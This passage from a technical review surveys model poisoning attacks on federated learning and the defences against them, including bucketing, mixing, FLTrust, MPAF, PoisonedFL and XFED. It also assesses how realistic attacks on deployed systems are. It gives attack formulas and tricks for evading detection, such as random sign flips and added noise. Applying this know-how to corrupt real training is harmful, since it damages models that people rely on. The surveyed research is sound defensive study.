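STRIKE did the most harm on FEMNIST. With the DnC defence, accuracy there was at least 75% under every older attack but fell to 17.6% under STRIKE. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE's gain over older attacks was often less than a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because honest updates are more skewed on FEMNIST and ImageNet-12 than on CIFAR-10. Centred clipping did badly on ImageNet-12 under every attack, which suggests that an unsuitable clipping limit was more to blame than STRIKE.

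The comparison also favours STRIKE because its reported results come from the most damaging of eight attack strengths, while the shift attack and inner product manipulation each had one fixed strength. The longer version of the paper, which describes this tuning, adds that STRIKE's default strength was usually enough to beat the older attacks on ImageNet-12.

To vary how much clients' data differed, they used a Dirichlet distribution to divide each class among clients. A low concentration parameter gives most of a class to a few clients. They tested values from 0.1 to 0.9, and IID data, on ImageNet-12 with the DnC defense. STRIKE's lead over the other attacks shrank as clients' data became more alike, which fits the skew explanation, though it stayed competitive even on IID data. They also write that accuracy under every attack generally rose as the parameter fell, but this may be a slip,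 since it would mean that models did better on more heterogeneous data.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' reply to the mimic attack is **bucketing**, which the server carries out before its usual aggregation rule.

1. It shuffles the $n$ updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of $s$ updates each.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies Krum, the median or another rule to these averages.

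In the example with one digit per client, buckets of two halve the squared distance between honest vectors, from 2 to 1. Buckets that contain a seven are still closer to one another than the other buckets are, so Krum still tends to select them. But these buckets usually also contain a second digit, and the pairs change every round.

Bucketing can also raise the malicious share by a factor of up to $s$, because one malicious update corrupts its whole bucket. With 5 malicious clients among 25, buckets of two could leave 5 of the 13 buckets corrupted (38%), and buckets of three could leave 5 of 9, a majority. The proof therefore caps $s$ at the malicious share that the rule can tolerate divided by the actual malicious share. For Krum the tolerable share is below a quarter, so with 20% malicious clients the proof allows only buckets of one, which means no bucketing.

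Karimireddy and colleagues used buckets of two anyway. Under the mimic attack on non-IID data, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% with the median, and from 78.9% to 91.2% with the geometric median. In the test without malicious clients, accuracy with the median rose from 80.4% to 95.6%. For practical use, they recommend centred clipping, which needed little help from bucketing, but the server has to choose a clipping limit that suits the spread of honest updates.

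### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for leaving too much to chance, since an unlucky shuffle can put malicious updates into many buckets. Its alternative, **nearest-neighbour mixing**, replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i} g_j$$

The server then applies its usual rule to $y_1, \dots, y_n$. In the example with one digit per client, each $y_i$ averages ten of the twelve updates and so omits at most two digits. Whichever $y_i$ Krum selects, the model learns at least eight digits in that round. The method must compare every pair of updates, as Krum does.

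If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, adding the mixing step gives a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

This bound on the coefficient approaches zero as the share of malicious clients does, whereas the paper's bound for Krum alone never falls below 6. With 50 clients, it improves on Krum's bound only when at most 4 are malicious. With 10 malicious clients, it is 18, compared with 8 for Krum alone.

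The experimental results were more encouraging than the bound. The experiments used MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, a concentration parameter of 0.1, and five attacks. The table shows accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most. With no malicious clients, averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
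| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy, probably because up to 4 of the 9 buckets contained a malicious update. Mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy with every rule, but accuracy still fell by at least 19 points in the worst case.

Mixing doesn't stop STRIKE. Liu and colleagues report ImageNet-12 accuracies under the attack of 39.6% for mixing with the median, 40.4% with the geometric median and 38.9% with DnC. All three rules were more accurate under STRIKE without mixing, which lowered DnC's accuracy by more than 14 points. The one-weight example shows how this can happen. Each of the eight lowest values has the other seven as its nearest neighbours, so mixing averages the malicious zeros into all eight and turns each into 0.19. The median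 of the ten values therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

### The error that no rule can avoid

In the earlier example of a hundred clients, where about ninety send 0 and ten send 3, the server could detect an attack from records of past rounds. With non-IID data it can't, because ten honest clients with unusual data might also send 3 in every round. The correct gradient is 0 if the ten are attackers and 0.3 if they are honest, so the server's safest estimate is 0.15, which is wrong by 0.15 either way.

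Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound for every training method, with any aggregation rule and any amount of memory. For some set of client losses, the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(\hat w) \rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[F(\hat w) - F^*] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right).$$

- $F$ is the average loss of the honest clients, and $F^*$ is its lowest possible value.
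- $\delta$ and $\mu$ are again the malicious share of the clients and the minimum curvature of the losses.
- $\zeta^2$ limits how much honest clients' data differ. It is the largest average squared distance allowed between one honest client's gradient, computed on all its data, and the average of those gradients.
- $\Omega$ means "at least of the order of", leaving out a constant factor. In the proof, that factor is a quarter for the squared gradient.

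The bound doesn't depend on the number of training rounds, so longer training can't remove the error. The bound doubles if either the share of malicious clients or the squared spread $\zeta^2$ doubles.

No method can therefore be fully robust on non-IID data without some further assumption. *Fixing by Mixing* calls its method optimal in the sense that the remaining error is of the same order as this bound. The bound describes a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular system will lose.

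Karimireddy and colleagues offer one way round it. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients are zero at the best weights, and the clients agree more and more as training approaches that point. They express this by replacing the fixed limit $\zeta^2$ with $B^2 \lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert^2$, which shrinks along with the average gradient. Training can then reach a point where the gradient is zero, provided that

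$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta},$$

where $c$ is a constant from the aggregation rule's own guarantee. With 10% malicious clients and $c = 1$, $B^2$ has to be below about 0.17. In the example with one digit per client it is 9.

They found that wider networks had a lower $B^2$ on MNIST, and they argue that the condition isn't strict in practice because allowing some fixed spread $\zeta^2$ can lower $B^2$. But that spread brings back the error that the assumption was meant to remove. And if two honest clients label the same picture differently, no model of any size can fit both labels.

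## Attacks that need no view of other clients' updates

Most of the stronger attacks so far rely on honest clients' updates. STRIKE and the mimic attack need access to them, and Min-Max needs at least a sample. Three attacks published between 2022 and 2026 need only the global model, which every selected client receives, and at most one client's own data.

### Fake clients and a fixed target

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) assumes that the attacker adds its own clients to the federation instead of taking over existing ones. These **fake clients** are devices simulated on the attacker's computer. They are cheap but have no genuine training data. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) orders attacks by cost and impact and places MPAF at one end of the range, as the attack that requires the least knowledge and ability.

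The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with the same architecture as the global model and poor accuracy, for instance one with random weights. In every round, each fake client sends

$$g_{\text{mal}} = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

which points from the current global model towards the base model. Cao and Gong set $\lambda$ to a million.

Under the plain mean, such a large multiple makes the model overshoot its target. Suppose there are 1,000 honest clients and 10 fake ones, and the server multiplies the mean update by a learning rate of 0.01, as in the tests on MNIST digits. The fake clients then move the model by $0.01 \times 10^6 \times 10/1010 \approx 99$ times its distance from the base model. It lands 98 times as far away on the other side, and the next round throws it back further still. In the experiments, 1% fake clients reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. Two simpler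 attacks did the same: random noise, and a "history attack" that reverses the last change in the global model.

The size of $\lambda$ hardly matters under the median and the trimmed mean, where the fake values work like the extreme values in Fang and colleagues' attack. With 100 fake clients and 1,000 honest ones whose values follow a bell curve, the trimmed mean shifts by about 0.2 standard deviations. The history attack can cause an equally large shift in one round, but the next round's shift may go the other way, whereas MPAF keeps the same target throughout. Cao and Gong suspect that these changes of direction are why the history attack fails against robust rules.

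The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the Purchase shopping records. Results were averaged over 20 runs, and the server was told how many values to trim. On Purchase, MPAF with 100 fake clients beside 1,000 honest ones lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32% (presumably percentage points), while the simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4%. With 250 fake clients, MPAF lowered it by 49%. Selecting only 1% of the clients in each round, rather than all of them, made little difference.

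Norm clipping gave partial protection. On Fashion-MNIST, with updates clipped before the trimmed mean was taken, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping. A tighter limit weakened the attack further but also made the model less accurate when there was no attack.

### Pushes that add up

MPAF's updates can change direction even though its target, the base model, stays fixed. Once a weight passes its value in the base model, $w' - w_t$ changes sign and the fake clients push the weight back. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured such reversals with the **flipping rate**, the share of weights for which the malicious update changes sign from one round to the next. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, MPAF's rate was always above 35%. The rate for Fang and colleagues' attack was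 about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. It was over 40% in the last 1,500 or so rounds, and the model recovered.

A short calculation shows how much this costs the attacker. Suppose that the attack still moves a weight by 0.001 per round after the server's defence has done its work. If the sign never changes, 1,000 rounds move the weight by 1. If the sign flips with probability $q$ in each round, the typical distance is only about

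$$0.001 \times \sqrt{1000 \times \frac{1-q}{q}},$$

which is 0.095 for a flipping rate of 10% and 0.039 for 40%. The calculation leaves out the honest clients, who push back as the weight strays.

PoisonedFL, the attack that Yueqi Xie and colleagues propose, therefore fixes the signs at the start. (The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.) The attacker draws a random list $s$ of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and every fake client sends

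$$g_{\text{mal},t} = \lambda_t\, v_t \odot s.$$

Here $v_t$ is a unit vector with non-negative entries that sets how far each weight is pushed relative to the others, and $\lambda_t$ sets the overall size of the push. The random signs don't depend on the training data. As with random noise, the attacker doesn't have to know which direction is harmful if it can push far enough.

To choose $v_t$, the attacker takes the last change in the global model, $u_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$, and subtracts its own previous update after scaling it to the same length:

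$$r_t = u_t - \frac{\lVert u_t \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{mal},t-1} \rVert}\, g_{\text{mal},t-1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{|r_t|}{\lVert r_t \rVert}.$$

The remainder $r_t$ is a rough estimate of what the honest clients sent. For example, suppose both signs in a two-weight model are +1, the last malicious update was (3, 4), and the global model changed by (0.3, −0.4). The scaled malicious update is (0.3, 0.4), the remainder is (0, −0.8), and $v_t$ is (0, 1). The attacker's next update therefore changes only the second weight, which had moved opposite to the attacker's chosen sign.

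The size is $\lambda_t = c_t \lVert u_t \rVert$, where $c_t$ starts at 8, so the next update in the example is (0, 4). The attacker lowers $c_t$ when the server seems to be filtering out its updates. To detect this, it compares the signs of the global model's movement over the last 50 rounds with $s$. If the malicious updates had no effect, about half the signs would match by chance. If the share that match is not significantly above half at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, but never lowers it below 0.5. In a model with a million weights, a match of 50.12% is enough to pass this test, so the attacker lowers $c_t$ only when the defence removes almost all of its influence.

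### PoisonedFL against eight defences

Yueqi Xie and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, by default with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. They give the share of fake clients as 20% because they count them relative to honest clients, but fake clients are a sixth of the total. The server selected a tenth of the clients in each round.

Three of the defences have not been described earlier in this report. FLAME removes clients whose models are outliers. FLCert trains several global models on different groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, but PoisonedFL's updates are consistent. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Five of the older attacks had access to every honest update.

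| Defence | No attack | Strongest of seven older attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 65.3% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Median | 65.5% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Norm clipping | 65.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| FLAME | 62.5% | 56.7% | 19.9% |
| FLCert | 62.1% | 38.4% | 10.0% |
| FLDetector | 65.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Only FLAME kept the model's accuracy clearly above guessing. With fake clients numbering 5% of the honest ones, the attack still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Across all datasets, the attack had its smallest effect on Purchase under FLAME, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 71.9%.

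The adjustable size matters against defences that discard whole updates, such as Multi-Krum and FLDetector. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 100,000, the attack worked much less well against these two, but about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping.

An attacker without data could also try to reconstruct some from the global models. Yueqi Xie and colleagues did this with the models from the first 40 rounds, and a classifier trained on the resulting synthetic digits was 90% accurate on real ones. They then ran the older attacks with these digits in place of genuine data. With median aggregation, Fang and colleagues' attack left the error rate at 4.7%, the same as without an attack, though it had reached 8.4% when the attacker could see the honest updates. PoisonedFL raised the error rate to 86.5% without using the synthetic digits or the honest updates.

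Because the fake clients' signs stay constant, a server could find them easily by flagging any client whose signs rarely change. The attacker can respond by flipping a random set of about 8% of the signs in each round and making the flipped entries tiny, so that they barely weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the detection rate to zero and still ruined the model's accuracy.

The server could also look for groups of identical updates. To avoid detection, each fake client adds its own random noise, about 1.2 times as long as the update itself. This doesn't overwhelm the attack, because different clients' noise mostly cancels. With about 24 fake clients in a round, the noise in their average is a quarter as long as the update they share.

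Rescaling the global model's total change to a preset length helped somewhat, but the error stayed high because rescaling doesn't alter the direction.

### Clients that work alone

Past global models are also useful to an attacker who controls real clients. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes FMPA, an attack that predicts the next global model from earlier ones by exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. The attacker then retrains the predicted model on its own data until the model is inaccurate, changing the weights as little as possible. The attacker can also aim for a chosen loss of accuracy, for instance to make a competitor's service slightly worse without anyone noticing.

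In FMPA, all the malicious clients send the same update, so they have to communicate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, April 2026) removes this requirement. Its malicious clients start with a shared goal and formula, but after that each one uses only its own data and the global models it has received. The attack in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (September 2026) instead uses a central server to coordinate the malicious clients.

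In XFED, the client first trains honestly and obtains $\phi$. It then sends

$$\phi_{\text{mal}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}.$$

(A second version uses the signs of $\phi$ and usually does less harm.) The client chooses $\mu$ to stay within the normal spread of honest clients, which it can't observe. It uses the global model's recent movements as a substitute. For each weight $j$, it takes the last eight changes and computes their median, $\text{med}_j$, and the median distance from that median, $\text{mad}_j$. Then

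$$\mu = \lVert \text{med} + 4\,\text{mad} \rVert.$$

Suppose a single weight has changed by 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20. The median is 0.05 and the median distance from it is 0.01, so $\mu$ is 0.05 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.09. The one large jump has no effect. $\mu$ is 4 median distances from the median, below the 5.19 at which a common rule of thumb for bell-shaped data counts a value as an outlier.

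Mouri and colleagues give an intuitive argument for this substitute but no proof. Large or scattered honest updates tend to produce large global steps, but the correlation can be weak. If honest updates differ widely and their differences cancel in the mean, the global step is small and the attacker will be more cautious than necessary.

The XFED paper calls $\phi$ an update but defines it as the client's complete weights after training. Under that definition, the formula shrinks all the weights towards zero in the same proportion, so XFED resembles MPAF with an all-zero base model and a much smaller step. This would explain how clients that never communicate can push in nearly the same direction, since they start each round from the same global model and therefore shrink nearly the same weights. If $\phi$ were only the change from training, the attack would reverse and scale each client's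 own update.

### Where XFED does the most harm

Besides familiar datasets, Mouri and colleagues used EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and a set of phone-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting or lying down. Most tests had 30 to 200 clients, 20% of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. The table gives attack impact in percentage points, first for the main version of XFED and then for the strongest of six older attacks.

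| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 / 14.3 | 26.1 / 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 / 21.3 | 51.2 / 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 / 11.9 | 21.9 / 22.4 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 / 23.6 | 63.2 / 20.1 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 / 25.2 | 28.4 / 16.9 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 / 35.2 | 29.9 / 17.2 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 / 4.5 | 53.6 / 52.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 / 34.1 | 67.5 / 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 / 8.3 | 8.8 / 9.4 |

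Mouri and colleagues claim success against eight defences, all of these except FLTrust, but the results vary widely. XFED is far ahead on MNIST against clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME, which look for whole updates that stand out from the rest, because its updates are built not to stand out. XFED's updates also differ from one another, because each client starts from its own honest training. This probably helps against FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that send similar updates. Even so, XFED lowered accuracy under FoolsGold by less than 7 points on EMNIST and on the phone-sensor data.

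The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum held up better on MNIST, where accuracy stayed at about 80% or above. Some of the older attacks lowered it slightly more, but they used more information. Fang and colleagues' attack, for example, relied on knowledge of the server's rule and on the malicious clients' pooled updates. Matching that attack without this information is notable, though a model with 80% accuracy still works.

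Raising the factor in $\mu$ from 4 to 100 reduced the attack's impact on MNIST under the plain mean from 81 points to 10. This drop is hard to explain. The plain mean has no filter to reject larger manipulations, so the impact should have grown. Mouri and colleagues note that extreme factors weaken the attack but don't say why they would do so without a filter.

Results were similar with many devices. In a test on Purchase with 10,000 clients, 1% of whom took part in each round, the impact under SignGuard was about 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and 73 points when 20% were.

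### Two very different results for PoisonedFL

Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL and found it much weaker than its designers had reported. The table compares the attack impact in the two papers, in percentage points. Both papers used MNIST and Purchase and set the share of malicious clients at 20%.

| Defence | MNIST, Yueqi Xie and colleagues | MNIST, Mouri and colleagues | Purchase, Yueqi Xie and colleagues | Purchase, Mouri and colleagues |
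|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 62.5 | 41.4 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 53.8 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 45.5 | 62.2 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 15.8 | 4.4 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 | 3.6 |

Training time probably explains much of the gap on MNIST. PoisonedFL depends on small pushes adding up over many rounds, and Mouri and colleagues trained for only 275, while the flipping-rate test on the same digits ran for well over a thousand. They also used just 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, whereas PoisonedFL's designers intended it for large populations of phones. Mouri and colleagues' Purchase figures come from their test with 10,000 clients, where the results for the first three rules are much closer.

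That explanation doesn't cover FLTrust, which nearly stopped the attack on Purchase in one paper and lost 46 points in the other. Mouri and colleagues say that PoisonedFL is highly sensitive to its settings, which may partly explain the difference.

### Clean data on the server

*FLTrust* (2020), by Cao, Fang and colleagues, is the defence mentioned earlier that weights each client's update by its agreement with the server's own. The server's operator collects a small clean dataset, the **root dataset**. If $g_0$ is the update that the server computes from it, each client's trust score is

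$$\text{trust}_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr),$$

and the server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$, which makes enormous updates useless, before it averages them with the scores as weights. A malicious update with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the server's counts a fifth as much as an honest one with 0.5. The designers tested FLTrust on six datasets and report that, even with a large share of malicious clients, it can match the accuracy that the plain mean achieves without an attack.

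Yueqi Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96.6% to 11.4% against FLTrust. This is surprising because, in a model with a million weights, a malicious update spread evenly across the weights with random signs has a cosine similarity of only about ±0.001 to the server's update. FLTrust should give it almost no trust, and none in the half of rounds when the similarity is negative. Xie's two co-authors, Fang and Gong, helped design FLTrust, so a faulty implementation of the defence is unlikely to explain the result.

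The uneven division of the push may be part of the reason, since chance can produce a larger cosine when most of the push falls on relatively few weights. This fits the finding that an even division did much less damage under FLTrust. Honest clients may also have had low scores, because each held only 50 digits and updates from so few examples are noisy.

In the tests by Mouri and colleagues, no attack lowered accuracy under FLTrust by more than 12.3 points on any dataset, and XFED lowered it by at most 8.8. They recommend FLTrust wherever the server can get a small trusted dataset. Where it can't, they suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

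The same paper says that a trusted dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server must not store client data. Zhang, Yao and colleagues make a similar objection and leave such defences out of their detailed evaluation. The objection is sound if the data come from clients, but much weaker if the operator gathers the examples itself, as FLTrust proposes. For instance, a keyboard company could pay people to write sample messages without any user's messages leaving their phone.

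It is harder to make the root dataset resemble client data that the operator can't see. Mouri and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 100 examples at random from the training data, which an operator without access to client data couldn't do. But they did measure how much harm a poor match does, by increasing the share of the root dataset that came from a single class on Purchase.

| Share from one class | Accuracy without attack | Impact of XFED, in points | Accuracy under XFED |
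|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 8.8 | 65.1% |
| 30% | 71.5% | 10.0 | 61.6% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 10.3 | 58.3% |
| 70% | 61.9% | 14.8 | 47.1% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 17.1 | 43.1% |

Moderate bias in the root dataset was tolerable, but a badly skewed one lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 14 points even without an attack. The test covers only one kind of mismatch between the root dataset and clients' data. Messages written by a company might have the right mix of topics and still differ from what people type to their friends.

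### Checking that clients are real

A server can defend against fake clients by verifying each client's identity before admitting it. Mouri and colleagues raise this objection to both MPAF and PoisonedFL, whose simulated devices would have to pass as real ones. Verification is easiest in cross-silo systems, where participants such as banks and hospitals often go through checks before they train a model together. Yueqi Xie and colleagues concede that their attack is harder to carry out in these systems.

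Verifying that clients are real devices doesn't stop XFED, because the clients it uses are real devices with real data, and verification doesn't show whether they trained honestly. It does remove the easy way to reach a malicious share of 20%, which is to add fake clients, limiting the attacker to the real clients it can take over.

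## How much damage is possible in deployed systems

In most experiments so far, about a fifth of the clients were malicious. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which has roughly a billion installations, that would be 200 million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with the much smaller shares of malicious clients they considered realistic, and concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them inside knowledge of a production system and also a stake in the result.

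### How many clients an attacker could control

The table compares their assumptions for cross-device systems with the usual settings in earlier papers on untargeted attacks.

| | Earlier papers | Production, cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | 20 to 50% | up to 0.01% |
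| Malicious share, data poisoning | 20 to 50% | up to 0.1% |
| Poisoned examples per malicious client | about as many as an honest client has | up to 100 times as many |

The limit for model poisoning is a tenth of the one for data poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device and stay there. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, not counting the work of gaining full control of it. At that price, 0.01% of a billion clients costs $2.5 million and 20% costs $5 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked phones or infect a popular app, but would then have to hide from anti-malware services. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app changed, and they could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Someone inside the company that makes the app might compromise more than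 10% of clients, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a malicious server.

These percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements. A percentage is also an odd way to express a limit that depends on cost. A hundred phones cost $2,500 and make up 0.00001% of the clients in a system with a billion, but 2% in a system with 5,000. The limits therefore suit the largest systems in the table much better than the smallest.

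### What random selection does for the server

Suppose that a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random. The expected number of malicious clients in the round is $pn$, and the chance of drawing none is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 0.1% of clients are malicious and each round samples 100 clients, a round includes 0.1 malicious clients on average, and about 90% of rounds include none.

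| Malicious share | Expected number among 100 | Rounds with none | Average loss of progress with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 20% | 20 | practically none | 40% |

The last column assumes that honest clients' updates agree, that the server clips updates to their usual length, and that malicious clients send reversed updates. When 0.1% of clients are malicious, two of them are selected for the same round only about once in 200 rounds, so attacks that rely on many matching updates can rarely work.

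One malicious client is enough to attack the plain mean successfully, so the damage depends on how often the server draws at least one. That depends on both the number of clients per round and the share of clients that are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a production server may draw up to 5,000 clients at once. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, a round of that size contains five of them on average, and fewer than 1% of such rounds contain none. Their experiments drew only 25 or 50 clients per round, and they found that larger rounds made model poisoning more harmful under the plain mean.

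The calculation also assumes that the server is no more likely to draw a malicious client than an honest one. The paper assumes this too when it says that unreliable connections affect both kinds equally. But an attacker has a reason to keep its devices online. If only 1% of honest phones are available at a given moment, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the population and keeps every device online has about 9% of the clients the server can choose from.

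### Results under the plain mean

For data poisoning, the malicious clients trained on mislabelled examples. They either swapped labels by a fixed rule or gave each example the label that was least likely according to a model trained on honest data. More mislabelled data made the update larger in magnitude and more harmful, so each malicious client used 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while an honest client had about 20 to 50.

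For model poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues introduced **projected gradient ascent**. The malicious client trains the global model to raise its loss on correct data, then rescales the update to the average length of honest ones. It then searches for the multiple of this update that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack does against the trimmed mean and the median. Against the plain mean, the client can skip the search and multiply the update by a huge constant such as $10^{20}$.

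The table gives accuracy under the plain mean, with attack impact in percentage points in brackets.

| Task | Clients | Drawn per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% (2.0) | 73.4% (10.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% (1.5) | 82.9% (3.7) |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% (0.1) | 76.4% (9.0) |

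These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives different ones for FEMNIST, where data poisoning lowers accuracy by about 5 points and model poisoning by only 2. A company might overlook a loss of 2 points but not one of 10. The starting accuracies also vary between sections. For example, Purchase starts at 81.2% in the description of the experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a production system. By that standard, all three model poisoning results in the table are significant.

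The way they measured accuracy also makes the plain mean look more robust than it is. They used the best accuracy from any round, but by their own account a single enormous update ruins the global model and prevents further learning. With 0.01% of clients malicious, the FEMNIST server would draw a malicious client about once in 200 rounds. Training lasted 500 rounds, so the chance of never drawing one was about 8%. The accuracy under attack therefore probably reflects what the model had learned before the first malicious update arrived, and most runs would have ended with a useless model. An operator would notice such a collapse and could restore an earlier copy, but further training would be exposed to the same attack.

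(The chance is also 8% for CIFAR-10, which trained for 1,000 rounds with half as many clients in each. Since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, that experiment presumably drew malicious clients by chance in every round instead of fixing a set of them beforehand.)

### Results with simple defences

The evidence for robustness is much stronger when the server uses norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets. In most settings, accuracy fell by less than 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious, a hundred times the assumed limit for model poisoning.

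Norm clipping did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean at these shares of malicious clients, and it takes far less computation than either. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients, while clipping only measures each update's length. Without an attack, clipping left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.6%, the same as the plain mean. With 10% of clients malicious, far above what the paper considers realistic, the attacks on FEMNIST did more damage under the trimmed mean than under clipping.

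Shejwalkar and colleagues tested whether small amounts of damage build up by running the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Models using Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean were unaffected, and those using clipping lost less than 5% in accuracy. This test came before PoisonedFL, an attack whose malicious updates accumulate over many rounds, which reduced a CIFAR-10 model defended by clipping to guessing. But PoisonedFL used one fake client for every five honest ones, so that result doesn't show how much damage it would do at 0.1%.

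An even simpler defence against data poisoning is to limit how many examples each client may train on. Data poisoning had a negligible impact on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 under every rule with up to 1% of clients malicious, even when those clients used 1,000 times as much data as honest ones. The server can't count a client's examples, but a data poisoner leaves the training software intact, so the software can enforce the limit.

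According to the paper, the plain mean was the only aggregation rule that applications used in practice in 2021. The paper's most reassuring results therefore describe what deployed systems could achieve by adding clipping, not how those systems worked at the time.

### Fake clients, malware and small federations

The low shares depend on each malicious client being a real device. An attacker with emulators can simulate devices for much less than $25 each. Shejwalkar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that production systems are protected against Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning. That is good advice, but it doesn't show how well existing checks work. The same paper cites a news report that Facebook shut down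 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019.

Mouri and colleagues consider malware a more realistic route than fake clients, because coordinating 200,000 devices in a federation of a million would be costly and firewalls might detect the traffic. In their hypothetical attack on a system such as Gboard, malware spreads through malicious apps or compromised software, detects when a phone is taking part in training, and alters its updates without contacting any other device. They cite precedents such as Stuxnet, which targeted particular industrial control systems, and Joker, which stole data through Android apps.

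These examples show that malware can spread quietly and select its targets, but it was not designed to alter machine-learning updates. If the compromised phones work independently, the attacker doesn't have to coordinate them, but still has to infect them and keep up with changes to the app. In a system with a billion clients, even 5%, the smaller share of compromised clients in the large test of XFED, would be 50 million phones.

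The difficulty is different in cross-silo systems because they have few participants. If ten hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 10% of the federation and takes part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues regard model poisoning as impractical here and didn't test it. Banks and hospitals have professional security staff and work under contract, so an outsider would have to break into a large organisation and stay there throughout training. Mouri and colleagues add that an attacker who wanted to control several clients would have to breach several secure networks. Both arguments are convincing about outsiders but weaker when a participant alters its own updates, for instance a bank that wants its competitors to have a worse fraud detector. The bank would risk a lawsuit if caught, but it wouldn't have to break into anything or cooperate with anyone.

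The paper did test data poisoning by the silos' users, such as a bank's customers. In a federation of 50 silos, the poisoning had negligible impact even under the plain mean, whether the malicious users were spread across the silos or concentrated in a few. This was because honest users far outnumbered them in the first case, and honest silos far outnumbered the compromised ones in the second.

### Secure aggregation

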